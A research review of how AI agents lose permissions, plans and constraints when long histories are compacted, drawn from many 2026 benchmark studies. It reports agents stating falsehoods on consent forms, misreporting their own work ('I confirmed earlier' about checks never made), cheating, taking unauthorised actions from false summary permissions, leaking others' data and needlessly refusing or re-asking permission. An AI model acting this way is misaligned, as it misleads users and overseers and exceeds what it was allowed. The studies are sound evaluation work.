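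The agent may have lost a detail or failed to use one it still had. After every action, the software gave it an updated file of facts, sources and results, and Vasudevan and colleagues describe their benchmark as a test of planning, not memory. However, the software repeated only the eight most recent exchanges word for word, so by step 65 the agent probably no longer saw the patient's exact answer. It could have retrieved the answer with a memory tool, which didn't count toward its limit of 150 actions.

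In all 16 scooter-world runs that reached every required outcome, the agent made a false statement on the consent form. Across the benchmark, the researchers ran 14 models three times in each world, or 1,974 runs in total. Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those (28%). In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Missing consent accounted for 82% of all permission failures, and the most common kind was sharing a patient's information without consent.

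The mistakes also recurred across runs. In 68% of cases where a model failed on a permission in a given world, it failed on that permission in at least two of its three runs. In 76% of runs, the agent read a short guide to obtaining consent. Within each model, the permission failure rate averaged 29% in runs where the agent had read the guide and 39% in runs where it hadn't. The agents chose whether to read it, so the guide may not have caused the whole difference.

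The benchmark's consent rules do not reproduce any particular law. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so it is unclear how often a human advocate under the same rules would make the same mistake.

Nobody told the agent to "continue" in the scooter case, but such a command would make this error easy to make. If the patient had written "Keep going until the scooter is ordered", the message would have confirmed the goal without mentioning the clinic. Under the standard that Zhao and colleagues derive from presupposition theory, the clinic's access would still be unresolved.

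The same distinction applies to the invoices. If the user lets the agent offer Birch ten extra days and then writes "Do the same for Cedar", they have named Cedar and arguably granted a new permission. "Keep doing that" gives the agent no such reason to offer Cedar anything. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to record that the original permission was for Birch.

### A record for each counterparty

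A record kept separately for each counterparty would put the name, date and source next to every fact the agent might rely on. Birch's record might look like this:

| Field | Example for Birch | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Birch Ltd, account 207, with its known names and email addresses | Researchers have tested linking names and voices to the right person in group conversations |
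| Last confirmed status | Invoice unpaid; ledger checked on 3 March | They have tested storing who said something and when, but not a separate date for the last check |
| Open commitments | Three instalments, agreed by phone with a colleague | A design proposal as a separate field |
| Scope of permission | Send reminders until 30 June; do not change payment terms | Benchmarks use such rules to grade agents or limit disclosure; keeping them in an agent's own record is a design proposal |

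The nearest tested design is a memory system by Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakerMem-R1*. It keeps every original message and also writes structured entries of the form

$$r = (x, \text{source}, \text{owner}, \text{scope}, \text{event}, \text{time}, \text{state}, \text{ref}).$$

Here $x$ is the content, the source is the person who supplied it, and the owner is the person it concerns. If a colleague reports that Birch has agreed to a payment plan, the colleague is the source and Birch is the owner. The scope shows whether the entry is about one person or the group, and the reference points to the original message. When something changes, the system keeps the old entry and links a new one to it.

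For a question about everyone, the system makes a row for each person on its list and searches for each one separately. If it finds no structured entry for someone, it searches that person's original messages, and if that fails too, it leaves the row empty. This would suit "do the same for the others", because a customer the agent knows nothing about would stand out. It would not reveal Birch's plan, because Birch's row would contain an unpaid invoice and look complete.

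With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model, the system answered 47.9% of the GroupMemBench questions correctly, compared with 44.6% for keyword search. With GPT-5.6-luna, it scored 42.7% and keyword search scored 46.2%. On SocialMemBench, another test with several speakers, the system's best score with DeepSeek was 69.2%, and the model scored 69.4% when given the entire conversation. So the structured record lets the system handle histories too long to read in full, but these results don't show that it reliably beats keyword search.

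The identity field is meant to prevent misattributed records. Jia, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dyadic Memory*, built a system for spoken conversations that recognises returning speakers by voice, links them to names and aliases, and stores who said what to whom. It scored 85.0 on their benchmark, compared with 61.4 for the best existing system. The test used synthetic speech with one fixed voice per person, which is probably easier to recognise than speech over a real telephone line. Still, if the business recorded its calls, a system like this could add Birch's plan to its records.

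One of its precautions would also work for text. The system accepts a voice match above one similarity threshold but updates the stored voice profile only above a higher one, so doubtful matches can't gradually corrupt the profile. Similarly, an agent could treat an email from an unfamiliar address as probably Birch's but wait for confirmation before changing Birch's record.

Permissions are the least tested part. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that without a clear scope, consent can spread indefinitely to parties the user never meant to authorise, and that another agent may assume it is still in force. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry for AI agents that act on behalf of companies. An entry could limit an agent to one market, cap its obligations at $10,000 and set an expiry date, and the other party could check these limits before dealing with the agent.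 With a similar register of patients' consent, the wheelchair clinic could have seen that the form did not cover it. Vasudevan and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether explicit permission checks reduce such failures.

### What fuller records expose

The more an agent stores about each customer, the more it can reveal to other customers. *GATEMEM* (2026) measures this with a memory shared by people with different access rights. Its 91 simulated histories cover medical, office, educational and household settings, and average 13 people and 223 messages or events each. At 2,218 points in these histories, someone asks a question. The agent knows who is asking and the access rules, and it must answer, withhold protected details, or treat deleted information as gone.

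The overall score multiplies three rates:

$$\text{score} = U\,(1-A)\,(1-F).$$

$U$ is the share of legitimate requests that the agent answers properly, $A$ is the share of restricted requests that it handles wrongly, usually by leaking something, and $F$ is the share of cases in which it fails to honour a deletion. The table gives $U$ and $A$ as percentages for GPT-5.4 with the full history, with an ordinary search of it, and with a search that also uses the access rules.

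| Setting | Full history: $U$ | Full history: $A$ | Ordinary search: $U$ | Ordinary search: $A$ | Search with rules: $U$ | Search with rules: $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 91.4 | 10.4 | 64.8 | 25.0 | 37.1 | 10.9 |
| Office | 89.6 | 33.9 | 74.0 | 29.8 | 76.0 | 19.9 |
| Education | 85.6 | 12.8 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Household | 73.4 | 16.8 | 51.1 | 19.0 | 39.1 | 14.7 |

Adding the rules to the search made leaks less common in all four settings. This did not reduce useful answers in the office setting, but in the medical setting the share of legitimate requests answered properly fell from 65% to 37%. In one case the agent refused to show a pharmacist a medication list that the pharmacist was entitled to see. The full history gave the best overall score in three of the four settings, reaching 80.1 in the medical setting, its highest. Mem0 never scored above 29 with this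 model.

Many leaks in the medical tests with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, came from indirect questions, confusion between patients, and requests by clinicians who were not assigned to the case. Blunt requests for someone else's data were not the main cause of leaks. One relative asked indirectly, by asking whether a chart was the Ortega patient's dermatology chart or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. The agent confirmed the first when it used Mem0 and the second when it used another memory system, A-Mem. It labelled both answers as redacted. Birch could learn about Cedar's waiver in the same way, by asking whether the business was waiving late fees for everyone or only for Cedar.

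Better retrieval may make agents leak more. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *MEMARENA*, simulated 50 people over 15 days and tested whether their assistants shared facts only with people allowed to know them. When five small open-weight models received exactly the right evidence, they disclosed the protected fact in 75% to 99% of the cases where they should have withheld it. With ordinary memory systems they did so in at most 19%, but mainly because the systems hadn't found the fact. Explicit refusals made up only 0.6% of the answers that leaked nothing. Even when told in the prompt that access was denied, the models given the right evidence disclosed the fact in 71% to 99% of cases. Larger models may comply more often, as GPT-5.4's lower leak rates in *GATEMEM* suggest, though the two tests differ in many other ways.

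The customers in such a record may never have agreed to it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of a personal agent that users connect to their own accounts, calls this asymmetric consent, because one person connects a mailbox or chat channel and the agent can then process everyone else's messages in it. Persistent histories add the risk that the agent will reuse information outside the context in which a person shared it. For example, Birch may have explained its cash problems to a colleague on the phone to get a payment plan. The agent needs the new due dates to avoid sending the wrong reminder, but it doesn't need to know about the cash problems.

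If Birch later disputes the terms, the dates in such a short record won't show what the two sides said, so the business might keep the full note where the agent can't read it and store only a reference in the record. It could also have the agent write each reminder with only one customer's record in its context window. Birch's email then couldn't mention Cedar's waiver, even if the model tends to disclose such details, but the agent also couldn't notice a waiver filed under the wrong customer.

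## Replay experiments on agents that resume after losing part of their history

An agent that has worked for weeks has probably lost part of its history to compaction by the time a user writes "Keep doing that". If it then makes a mistake, researchers can't tell from its log what it would have done with the full history, but they can find out with a replay. They save a session at one moment, including the conversation, the files and the state of the tools, then restart it many times from that copy, changing only what the agent remembers. They need many runs because a language model can act differently on the same input.

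Let $s$ be the saved session, $m$ and $m'$ two versions of the agent's memory, and $Y=1$ the outcome of interest, such as a reminder going to Alder. The effect of the change in memory is

$$\Delta_s = P(Y=1 \mid s, m) - P(Y=1 \mid s, m').$$

Both sets of runs start from the same $s$, so nothing that happened earlier in the session can explain the difference.

Comparing logged runs with and without compaction doesn't show how compaction affects an agent. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, agents succeeded in 41.1% of runs with compaction and 23.4% of runs without it, even when each combination of environment, workload and model counted equally. That doesn't mean compaction helped, because an agent that gives up early never fills its context window, so early failures end up among the runs without compaction.

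In a replay, the outside world also stays the same between when the researchers save the session and when they restart it. For example, no customer pays during that time. These experiments therefore cover records that compaction loses or distorts, but not records that become outdated while the agent is idle.

### A plan lost before the agent could carry it out

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, built their test from a coding session that had gone wrong without their intervention. The user, played by another language model, complained that text copied with the mouse from Pi, a program for running coding agents, contained stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, investigated for 333 log entries. In reasoning hidden from the user, it decided to intercept Pi's copy function so that ordinary copying would produce clean text.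 Compaction removed that reasoning before the agent had written any of the code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that "The mouse-selection copy has no hook".

Woolford and Suzuki saved the session just before that compaction and replayed it with different kinds of memory. They counted a run as keeping its direction if the code it finally committed intercepted Pi's copy function.

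| What the agent had to work from | Runs that kept the direction |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| TC: every user message and all the agent's visible text, word for word, with a short tag for each tool call, notes on what was missing, and a tool for searching the full session | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| TC without the notes on what was missing | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| TC without access to the agent's earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 (57%) |
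| pi-vcc: a digest under headings, with the most recent stretch of work and a search tool | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| Pi's default: a summary written by the model | 13 of 35 (37%) |

TC did significantly better than the digest ($p = 0.0028$) and the summary ($p = 0.0052$). Because Woolford designed TC, the study's safeguards against bias matter. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Three instances of Claude Opus scored the runs without seeing which method each had used, and they agreed on every run in this comparison.

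When the agent had its full history, it always chose to intercept the copy function. Runs that changed direction didn't necessarily produce bad work. For instance, a separate command for clean copying would have been a reasonable design.

Pi restarts the agent automatically after compaction, so nobody typed "continue" in this experiment. If a user had typed it, the word would have meant "build what you have just decided on". The agent still had the request and the files, but it had lost the text that established what "continue" meant.

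### Two ways for a decision to survive

None of the three methods kept the reasoning in which the agent made its decision. Woolford and Suzuki suggest the decision could still reach the resumed agent in two ways.

The agent could look up the explicit statement if it had a tool that could access its old reasoning and thought to use it. With TC, six runs recovered the plan this way. Five adopted it immediately and kept the same direction. The sixth looked it up too late, after it had already reread Pi's code without the plan and started in a different direction.

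The agent could also infer the decision from what it had said and done afterwards. Just after forming the plan, it had written, "Let me check how the extension UI context is wired", and searched the code for that connection. In 28 of the 70 runs with no access to the old reasoning, the agent quoted or paraphrased that sentence, and it kept the direction in 21 of those (75%). It kept the direction in 19 of the other 42 runs (45%).

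Agents kept the direction more often when they had the plan in mind before going back to Pi's code. Across all the Qwen runs with compaction, agents that had already stated the plan when they reread the key file kept the direction in 65 of 76 cases, compared with 38 of 86 for agents that reread it without the plan. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the table, because the researchers assigned the type of memory but not what an agent quoted or thought of. An agent that stated the plan early may have been more careful in other ways.

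Without TC's notes on what was missing, the agent kept its direction a little less often, but the difference wasn't significant ($p = 0.18$). The notes did seem to affect what the agent looked for. With them, 8 of 37 searches were about the design or earlier decisions, compared with none of 37 without them.

Suppose the agent sending reminders switched in the second week from Cedar's director to its accounts office because the director had complained. If the old emails are still in its context, the agent can see the switch and infer that "keep doing that" means writing to the accounts office. If it has only a summary line such as "Cedar: three reminders sent", it has to choose an address again.

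### Doubts that came back without their answers

Even among the 15 agents with a full history, six had doubts about the plan. They worried that the copy function would be hard to intercept, that the fix would be fragile, or that it wouldn't count as a normal extension. All six decided in favour of the plan, most within an entry or two.

After compaction, an agent could reread the same code and have the same doubts, but it no longer had the answers. In 35 of the 56 runs that lost the direction under the three main methods, the agent came to believe that an extension couldn't intercept Pi's copying. Similarly, an agent chasing invoices might wonder whether it can email Cedar's director, find the user's message allowing it, and begin a draft. If compaction then removes that message, the agent can easily wonder again and may decide against emailing the director.

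Of Pi's 35 default summaries, 26 also supplied a wrong answer, stating flatly that the copying couldn't be intercepted although the agent had concluded the opposite. Most of the resumed agents mentioned the summary or compaction, so they had some indication that their information was second-hand. Twelve checked a specific claim in the summary, but nearly always one about trailing spaces, which was quick to test. They tended to accept the claim about interception, and some treated it as their own finding. One wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API to intercept copySelection", though it had never done so.

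In this confusion of source, the agent misattributes a record to itself. This makes it less likely to check, since it has less reason to repeat work it believes it has done. How much harm this did here is less clear. In the Qwen runs, the summary's verdict had no clear link to the outcome, and several agents overturned a strongly negative verdict.

The difference between methods was larger on a second model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. When it resumed the same session, Terra kept the direction in 14 of 20 runs with the version of TC that couldn't reach the old reasoning, and in none of 20 with the default summary. All of Terra's summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation, and 16 included the conclusion that there was no supported way to intercept the copying. An agent that believes its investigation is over will take "continue" to mean moving on to something else. But Terra's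 reasoning is hidden, so Woolford and Suzuki couldn't trace how it used the summaries.

The researchers left pi-vcc out of the Terra comparison after a pilot of ten runs. In five of them, Terra stopped to ask the user to finish a message that was already complete. The digest had cut the message short without marking the cut.

All these results come from one session, and more runs can't make up for that. Suppose the effect of a memory method varies between sessions with variance $\tau^2$, and the random variation within a session contributes $\sigma^2/n$ when there are $n$ runs per method. An average over $k$ sessions then has variance

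$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}.$$

With $k=1$, increasing $n$ reduces only the second term, so the results are fairly precise for this session but provide little information about the average session. Woolford and Suzuki have so far found only a few similar cases, all less clear-cut. They also report that in Woolford's earlier study, TC's advantage in retaining facts and commitments shrank with a frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

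### Finding out how far the work had got

To resume a task, an agent needs to know not only what it was doing but also where it stopped. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured this on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had each of twelve models shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then resumed from the saved state and was allowed only as many actions as the successful run had used after that point.

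The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% when Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models, wrote the summaries. These figures may overstate the effect of losing history, because even an agent with its full history might need a few more actions than the run that set the limit. Also, few real systems would compress the history this much by default.

Compacting the history later rather than earlier lowered success on web research from 52.9% to 34.6% but raised it on coding from 64.0% to 86.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this difference to where progress is stored, since a research agent's findings are mostly in the conversation and a coding agent's edits are in the files. When they gave the coding agent no history at the three-quarter point, it still finished 71.9% of the tasks from the edited files, compared with 15.6% from the original files.

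The agent can count the reminders it sent to Cedar even if its summary omits the number, because the sent folder holds every email. But Cedar's remark in a chat that it would pay after the holidays may exist only in the context window.

Chen and colleagues also examined the failures and found that when a summary had left out something critical, agents were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat completed work. Summaries that presented a tentative idea as settled were more common among runs that ended early (56.7%) than among those that ran out of actions (46.0%). An agent sending the reminders could make the same errors by emailing Cedar twice in one week, or by no longer chasing Birch because its summary had changed "may have agreed a plan" to "has agreed a plan".

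A separate benchmark with almost the same name, *Compact-Bench* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), tested unfinished software repairs. According to Woolford and Suzuki, Sun and colleagues had an agent continue each repair from the same files, once with the full history and once with only a summary. Some summaries kept the file's name and most or all of the code needed for the fix, but the agent still failed to complete repairs that it completed with the full history. It lacked the state of the work, such as which ideas it had ruled out and what remained to be done. Similarly, a summary could list every customer, amount and due date correctly but not show an agent which reminders were outstanding.

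#### What it costs to work it out again

An agent can often recover a lost history by investigating. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measure the extra effort this takes. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks, left the files unchanged, and had another agent take over with one of four kinds of information. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, meaning the new agent's actions and the tool results it received.

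| Model taking over | Files only | Full event log | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 | 51.4%, 53 | 50.8%, 55 |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 39 |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 | 43.6%, 123 | 44.8%, 125 |

Any account of the earlier work reduced the number of events by 20% to 59% and the total text the model had to process by 42% to 63%. The gains in tasks solved were smaller, and for the two kinds of notes they were significant only with Devstral. Counting only finished tasks would therefore miss most of the benefit of a good handoff.

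The effort was greatest when the first agent had run a test, seen it fail and started to respond. The new agent couldn't tell from the files alone what the first one had tested or why it had changed the code, and the median effort rose to between 122 events (with Qwen) and 191 (with Devstral). A half-finished exchange with a customer is probably similar. An agent that finds a draft to Birch with a lower amount can't tell whether the user agreed to a discount or the first agent made a mistake.

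In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the files already contained a correct fix, so the right way to continue was to leave the fix alone.

Investigating is also safer in a code repository. In *SkillHorizon*, agents whose context no longer held an earlier result they needed passed 77.2% of checks at the first attempt, compared with 84.5% when the result was still there. Further attempts narrowed the gap to about two points but required twice as many extra checks. A coding agent can rerun a check without bothering anyone, but an agent that has to ask Birch again for the payment dates also takes up the customer's time.

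### Rules that exist only in the conversation

A resumed agent may know its task and progress but not the limits the user set. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, counted how often summaries omitted such limits. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. The rules appeared once, in the user's first message, so after compaction the agent had them only if the summary repeated them.

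Of the three rules, an average of 0.92 were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, although the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the one before, so a rule that drops out seldom comes back. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both are older models, and newer ones may do better.

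The loss didn't show up in the agents' scores. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to test, performance was about the same whether compaction came early or late. Salle and colleagues argue that most benchmarks set one fixed goal and leave the agent's work on disk, where the agent can reread nearly everything it needs except the rules. Losing the rules doesn't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

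Salle and colleagues also used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary left out 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second model that judged the same summaries. It left out 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. This part of the study compared texts and didn't examine what the agents did next.

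If the same pattern held for the reminders, a summary would usually keep "send weekly reminders to Alder, Birch and Cedar" but more often lose "show me the first one before it goes out" and "don't contact Birch's director". A user who writes "continue" probably assumes those limits still apply, and the agent's work would look normal until the agent broke one.

### Permissions that nobody gave

Summaries can also contain permissions and restrictions that were never in the history. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested how these affect the agent's next instance. After compaction, the new instance receives its standing instructions, its predecessor's summary and the sentence "Continue the task." It doesn't see the user's original request, so it has to learn what the task is from the summary.

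The tasks involve invented customer records, reports and code. A separate ledger lists what the agent may do to each target and whose approval it needs, and a log records each approval and withdrawal, so Chu could check every claim about permission against the facts. On new examples of tasks held back from development, two small open-weight models wrote false claims at these rates:

| Model | Summaries with an unsupported restriction | Summaries with an unsupported permission |
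|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% | 1.3% |

Two AI readers confirmed each case, but they read only summaries that a set of rules had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. An author checked 60 flagged and unflagged items and agreed with the AI readers on 78%. In most of the disagreements, the author found more false claims than they did. Three larger models wrote unsupported restrictions in 0.3% to 1.7% of their summaries and unsupported permissions in up to 0.9%.

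#### How one approval comes to cover others

In the development tasks, eight of the nine confirmed false permissions either restated an approval to delete one record as covering others, or described a request that was still pending as approved. The first kind needs only a small loss of detail. If the user approves a waiver of Cedar's late fee, the approval names an action and a target. A summary line such as "late-fee waivers approved" keeps the action and drops the target:

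$$\text{approved}(\text{waive fee}, \text{Cedar}) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{approved}(\text{waive fee}, x) \text{ for every customer } x.$$

An instance that continues from this line could waive Alder's fee too and believe the user had agreed. The agent that showed a wheelchair clinic a consent form meant for a doctor's office changed a permission in the same way.

In the held-out tasks, false permissions usually arose in other ways. Of 42 cases, 18 followed an approval that somebody had later withdrawn, and 21 followed a remark by a person with no authority to approve, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval". In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary presented the approval as still valid once a maintenance window opened. The next instance renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with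 neutral filler, the instance never renamed the folder.

Chu repeated this for 30 summaries, with four runs each. The filler reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120. When Chu replaced other sentences instead, the number was 25. Instances with the full history took no unauthorised actions.

The result is post hoc, because Chu decided to pool two sets of summaries after seeing them separately. The test counts only summaries whose rate changed. In each set the rate fell for five and rose for none, which gives a two-sided p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^5 \approx 0.06$. Pooling gives ten falls and no rises, or $2 \times (1/2)^{10} \approx 0.002$. But all ten summaries came from gpt-oss-20b and only four task templates, so they are less independent than the test assumes. In a later set, unauthorised actions fell from 17 to 11 of 48 runs, which wasn't significant.

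#### Restrictions that nobody imposed

An unsupported restriction has a milder effect. The agent stops to ask about something the user has already allowed, so a user who has just written "continue" has to repeat the permission. Chu's pre-specified test found no significant effect of removing such restrictions. The next instance asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 of 148 with the filler ($p = 0.58$). A follow-up on new examples found an effect ($p = 0.027$), but it depended on a few templates, and a further pre-specified check didn't support it ($p = 0.11$).

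In the development tasks, by contrast, the filler had reduced the number of runs in which the next instance asked for approval from 251 to 151 of 256. Nearly all of the restrictions in those tasks were entirely made up, which may be why removing the sentence helped more there. In the held-out tasks, most restrictions followed a request that the system had rejected because the agent had named the wrong target. One agent asked to publish to "release notes for version 4.2" when the permitted target was called "release-notes", and its summary then listed approval as a next step. With that line deleted, the next instance still didn't have the right name. When Chu wrote in the true permission, including the target, the next instance asked for approval in only 43 of 148 runs. Likewise, if an agent's email to Birch bounces and its summary reports that contacting Birch needs approval, the next instance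 needs Birch's correct address more than it needs the line removed.

Chu's original instructions to the agent included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with one that limited approval to actions named in the rules or the user's request cut these unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries in the held-out tasks. The agents asked for approvals they needed about as often as before. The new sentence was accurate because the tasks included every required approval in writing. In a business where the bookkeeper knows that discounts need the owner's consent but nobody has written it down, the same sentence could lead an agent to skip a necessary question.

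Supplying the correct permissions doesn't always cancel a false one. Chu planted the same false approval in otherwise sound summaries, and the next instance took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions at the end of the summary reduced this only to 42, while replacing the false sentence with filler reduced it to one. An agent that finds "late-fee waivers approved" in its summary and the user's actual message in its mailbox may therefore still waive Alder's fee, unless something also removes or corrects the false line.

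## Experiments on acting, looking something up or asking first

An agent with a faulty record can still avoid sending a wrong email if something prompts it to check first. Zhao and colleagues, whose standard for a licensed action requires an agent to look something up or ask, also measured how often agents do so. They gave each agent a request such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and tools to search, open a record and permanently cancel a reservation. In most of the tests, two reservations fit the name equally well, so the correct response was to ask which one the user meant.

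The researchers kept the request the same and varied what the search returned. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent went ahead without asking. It covers 36 earlier models and three of the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI as of October 2026. Each model had about 80 runs per row, spread over 16 tasks.

| What the search returned | Earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
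|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| The first of two, with no warning | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| The first of two, from a tool whose description mentions this limit | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the earlier models could report the count when asked for it separately, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the 54%. Most of those models still acted in at least a quarter of the runs that showed the count. When agents opened the second reservation, they went on to cancel or do something similar in 8% of runs, compared with 74% when they didn't open it. Because the agents chose whether to open it, part of that difference may reflect more cautious agents. But when the researchers raised gpt-oss-120b's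 reasoning effort from low to high, it opened the second reservation in 95% of runs instead of 8%, and acted in 3% instead of 95%. It still acted on nearly every request that had only one match.

The newest models always opened the second reservation when the search results included it in their count, and they never acted. When the results omitted it, they acted almost as often as when there was only one reservation. Zhao and colleagues had proved this limit, and it applies to Birch because even a model that is careful with conflicts it can see cannot look up a phone call that nobody recorded.

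A general warning would not single Birch out either. The note that others may match made the newest models stop, but it stopped them just as often when only one reservation existed. In that case, they acted in 4% to 13% of runs.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a general instruction to act only within what the user's words authorise, and to ask if several records fit. When the screen showed a count of two, this instruction cut the earlier models' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. However, 16 of the 36 models then acted on no more than a quarter of clear requests. Only seven both kept acting when one record matched and mostly stopped when two did.

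### Reasons the user leaves out

The request "Keep reminding Alder" doesn't say that Alder owes money, and a second set of tasks suggests that this omission matters. In these tasks, the user asked for an action and gave a reason, as in "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty", but the folder's record showed one item. The 27 earlier models that acted reliably when the reason was true carried out the request in 28% of runs when it was false. They did so in 67% of runs when the same request gave no reason. Deleting the folder is not clearly wrong in that version, because the user never said it was empty, but the comparison shows that agents treated a stated reason as something to check.

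A user could apply this by writing "Keep reminding Alder, who still hasn't paid". If the agent then opened an up-to-date ledger, it could compare that claim with the entry. The result seems to conflict with the STALE benchmark, where models did worse when questions assumed an outdated fact. One possible reason is that the folder's item count appeared in the same search result as the folder, whereas in STALE the contrary evidence was somewhere in a long history.

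Stating a reason can also backfire. The 18 models that acted reliably on a single record still acted in 65% of runs with a count of two reservations, and this rose to 78% when the user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva". These models seem to have checked the user's claims only when they concerned the record in hand, and trusted the rest.

A further variation is closer to "do the same for the others." The user asked the agent to cancel Daniel Okafor's reservation and then "also" Sophia Silva's. Okafor had one reservation, but Silva had two, and the search listed both. Even so, 29 of the 36 earlier models acted on the second request in at least a third of runs, and in 87% of the runs where the agent acted, it acted on both matching records. A clear first request apparently made it easier for agents to go ahead with an unclear second one. This test did not include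 the newest Claude and GPT models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro acted in 4% or 15% of runs, depending on its reasoning effort.

### Changing the wrong customer's account

These tasks were short and artificial, so Zhao and colleagues also modified tau-bench, an established benchmark in which an agent handles a shop's customer service. The agent can search for an account by name and zip code, and the search returns only the first match. No two customers in the original data share both. For each of 87 tasks, they added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the original one, and they ran 13 earlier models.

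When the other customer came first in the database, the agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. Newer models did little better, with Claude Opus 5.5 changing the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7 of 40.

The researchers then replaced the search with versions that returned every match, returned every match with part of the street address masked, or returned no account until the user supplied a matching street. The table shows percentages of conversations between the earlier models and a simulated user who knew the right street. In the second row, the other customer always comes first, and the next two rows average over both orders.

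| Search | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one customer fits | – | – | 66.0 |
| Returns the first match | 25.8 | 92.0 | 11.8 |
| Returns every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Returns every match, partly masked | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| Requires a matching street | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 |

With masking, much of the leak occurred in the agent's question instead. Agents read out both street names so the user could choose, which revealed the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could happen. Requiring the user to give the street avoided both problems without reducing the number of completed tasks. The design guarantees its two zeros as long as the user knows the street and tells the truth. For reminders, a business could similarly have the agent find customers by account number, so that a search for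 "Alder" cannot return Alder Services instead of Alder Ltd.

Opus 5.5 and Sol changed the wrong account 14 times even after questioning which account was right. None of these changes followed an answer that identified the account. Ten followed an answer that didn't distinguish between the two customers, and four came after the user told the agent to continue with an account it had described as verified. In those four conversations, the user's instruction looked like approval but was based on the agent's own mistake.

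A rate of one in four is far too high for ordinary business software. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools and found that about 40% of the connectors and toolkits that limit their results don't indicate when more exist. In most cases, the underlying service reports that there are more results, but the tool drops this information. Nearly all of these tools return at least ten records, though, so two customers with the same name would both appear. Only four tools clearly returned just the first of several matches.

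### Whom to ask, the ledger or the user

An agent that is unsure about something has to work out where to find the answer. It can check the ledger to see whether Alder has paid, but only the user knows what they meant by "the usual extension". *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tests this choice with the Memory-Clarification Boundary benchmark. A model receives information from an earlier conversation and a later situation in which it might matter. The model must choose whether to save the information permanently, use it just this once, verify it against an outside source, or ask the user.

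In one example, a note that a restaurant is open tonight needs checking before anyone relies on it next month. In another, the request is "Make it like last time", and the model should ask a question if this could refer to several earlier items. This second example is close to a continuation command, but the model only has to choose what to do and doesn't carry anything out.

The test contains 18 items that call for verifying and 12 that call for asking. In one version the models named their choice, and in another they called a tool, such as one that checks a source or one that asks the user. The table shows the percentage of each kind of item that the model got right in the first version, when it was given only definitions of the four choices.

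| Model | Verify: naming the choice | Ask: naming the choice | Verify: calling a tool | Ask: calling a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89 | 50 | 56 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 50 | 78 | 58 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 72 | 42 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

All four models recognised the need to verify more often than the need to ask, and the same was true with two other prompts. However, only three of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and none of those three involved a Claude model. With 12 items, one more right answer would raise a score by eight points. Some models also chose verification too readily. Haiku, for example, was right only 47% of the time when it chose to verify.

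Accuracy over all 70 items fell when the models had to call tools, from 81% to 53% for Sonnet and from 63% to 16% for Gemma. Gemma saved the information to memory 41 times and never asked the user. The two versions of the test also differed in their instructions, so tool use may not explain the whole drop. Still, real agents act through tools, and a model that can name the right step may not take it.

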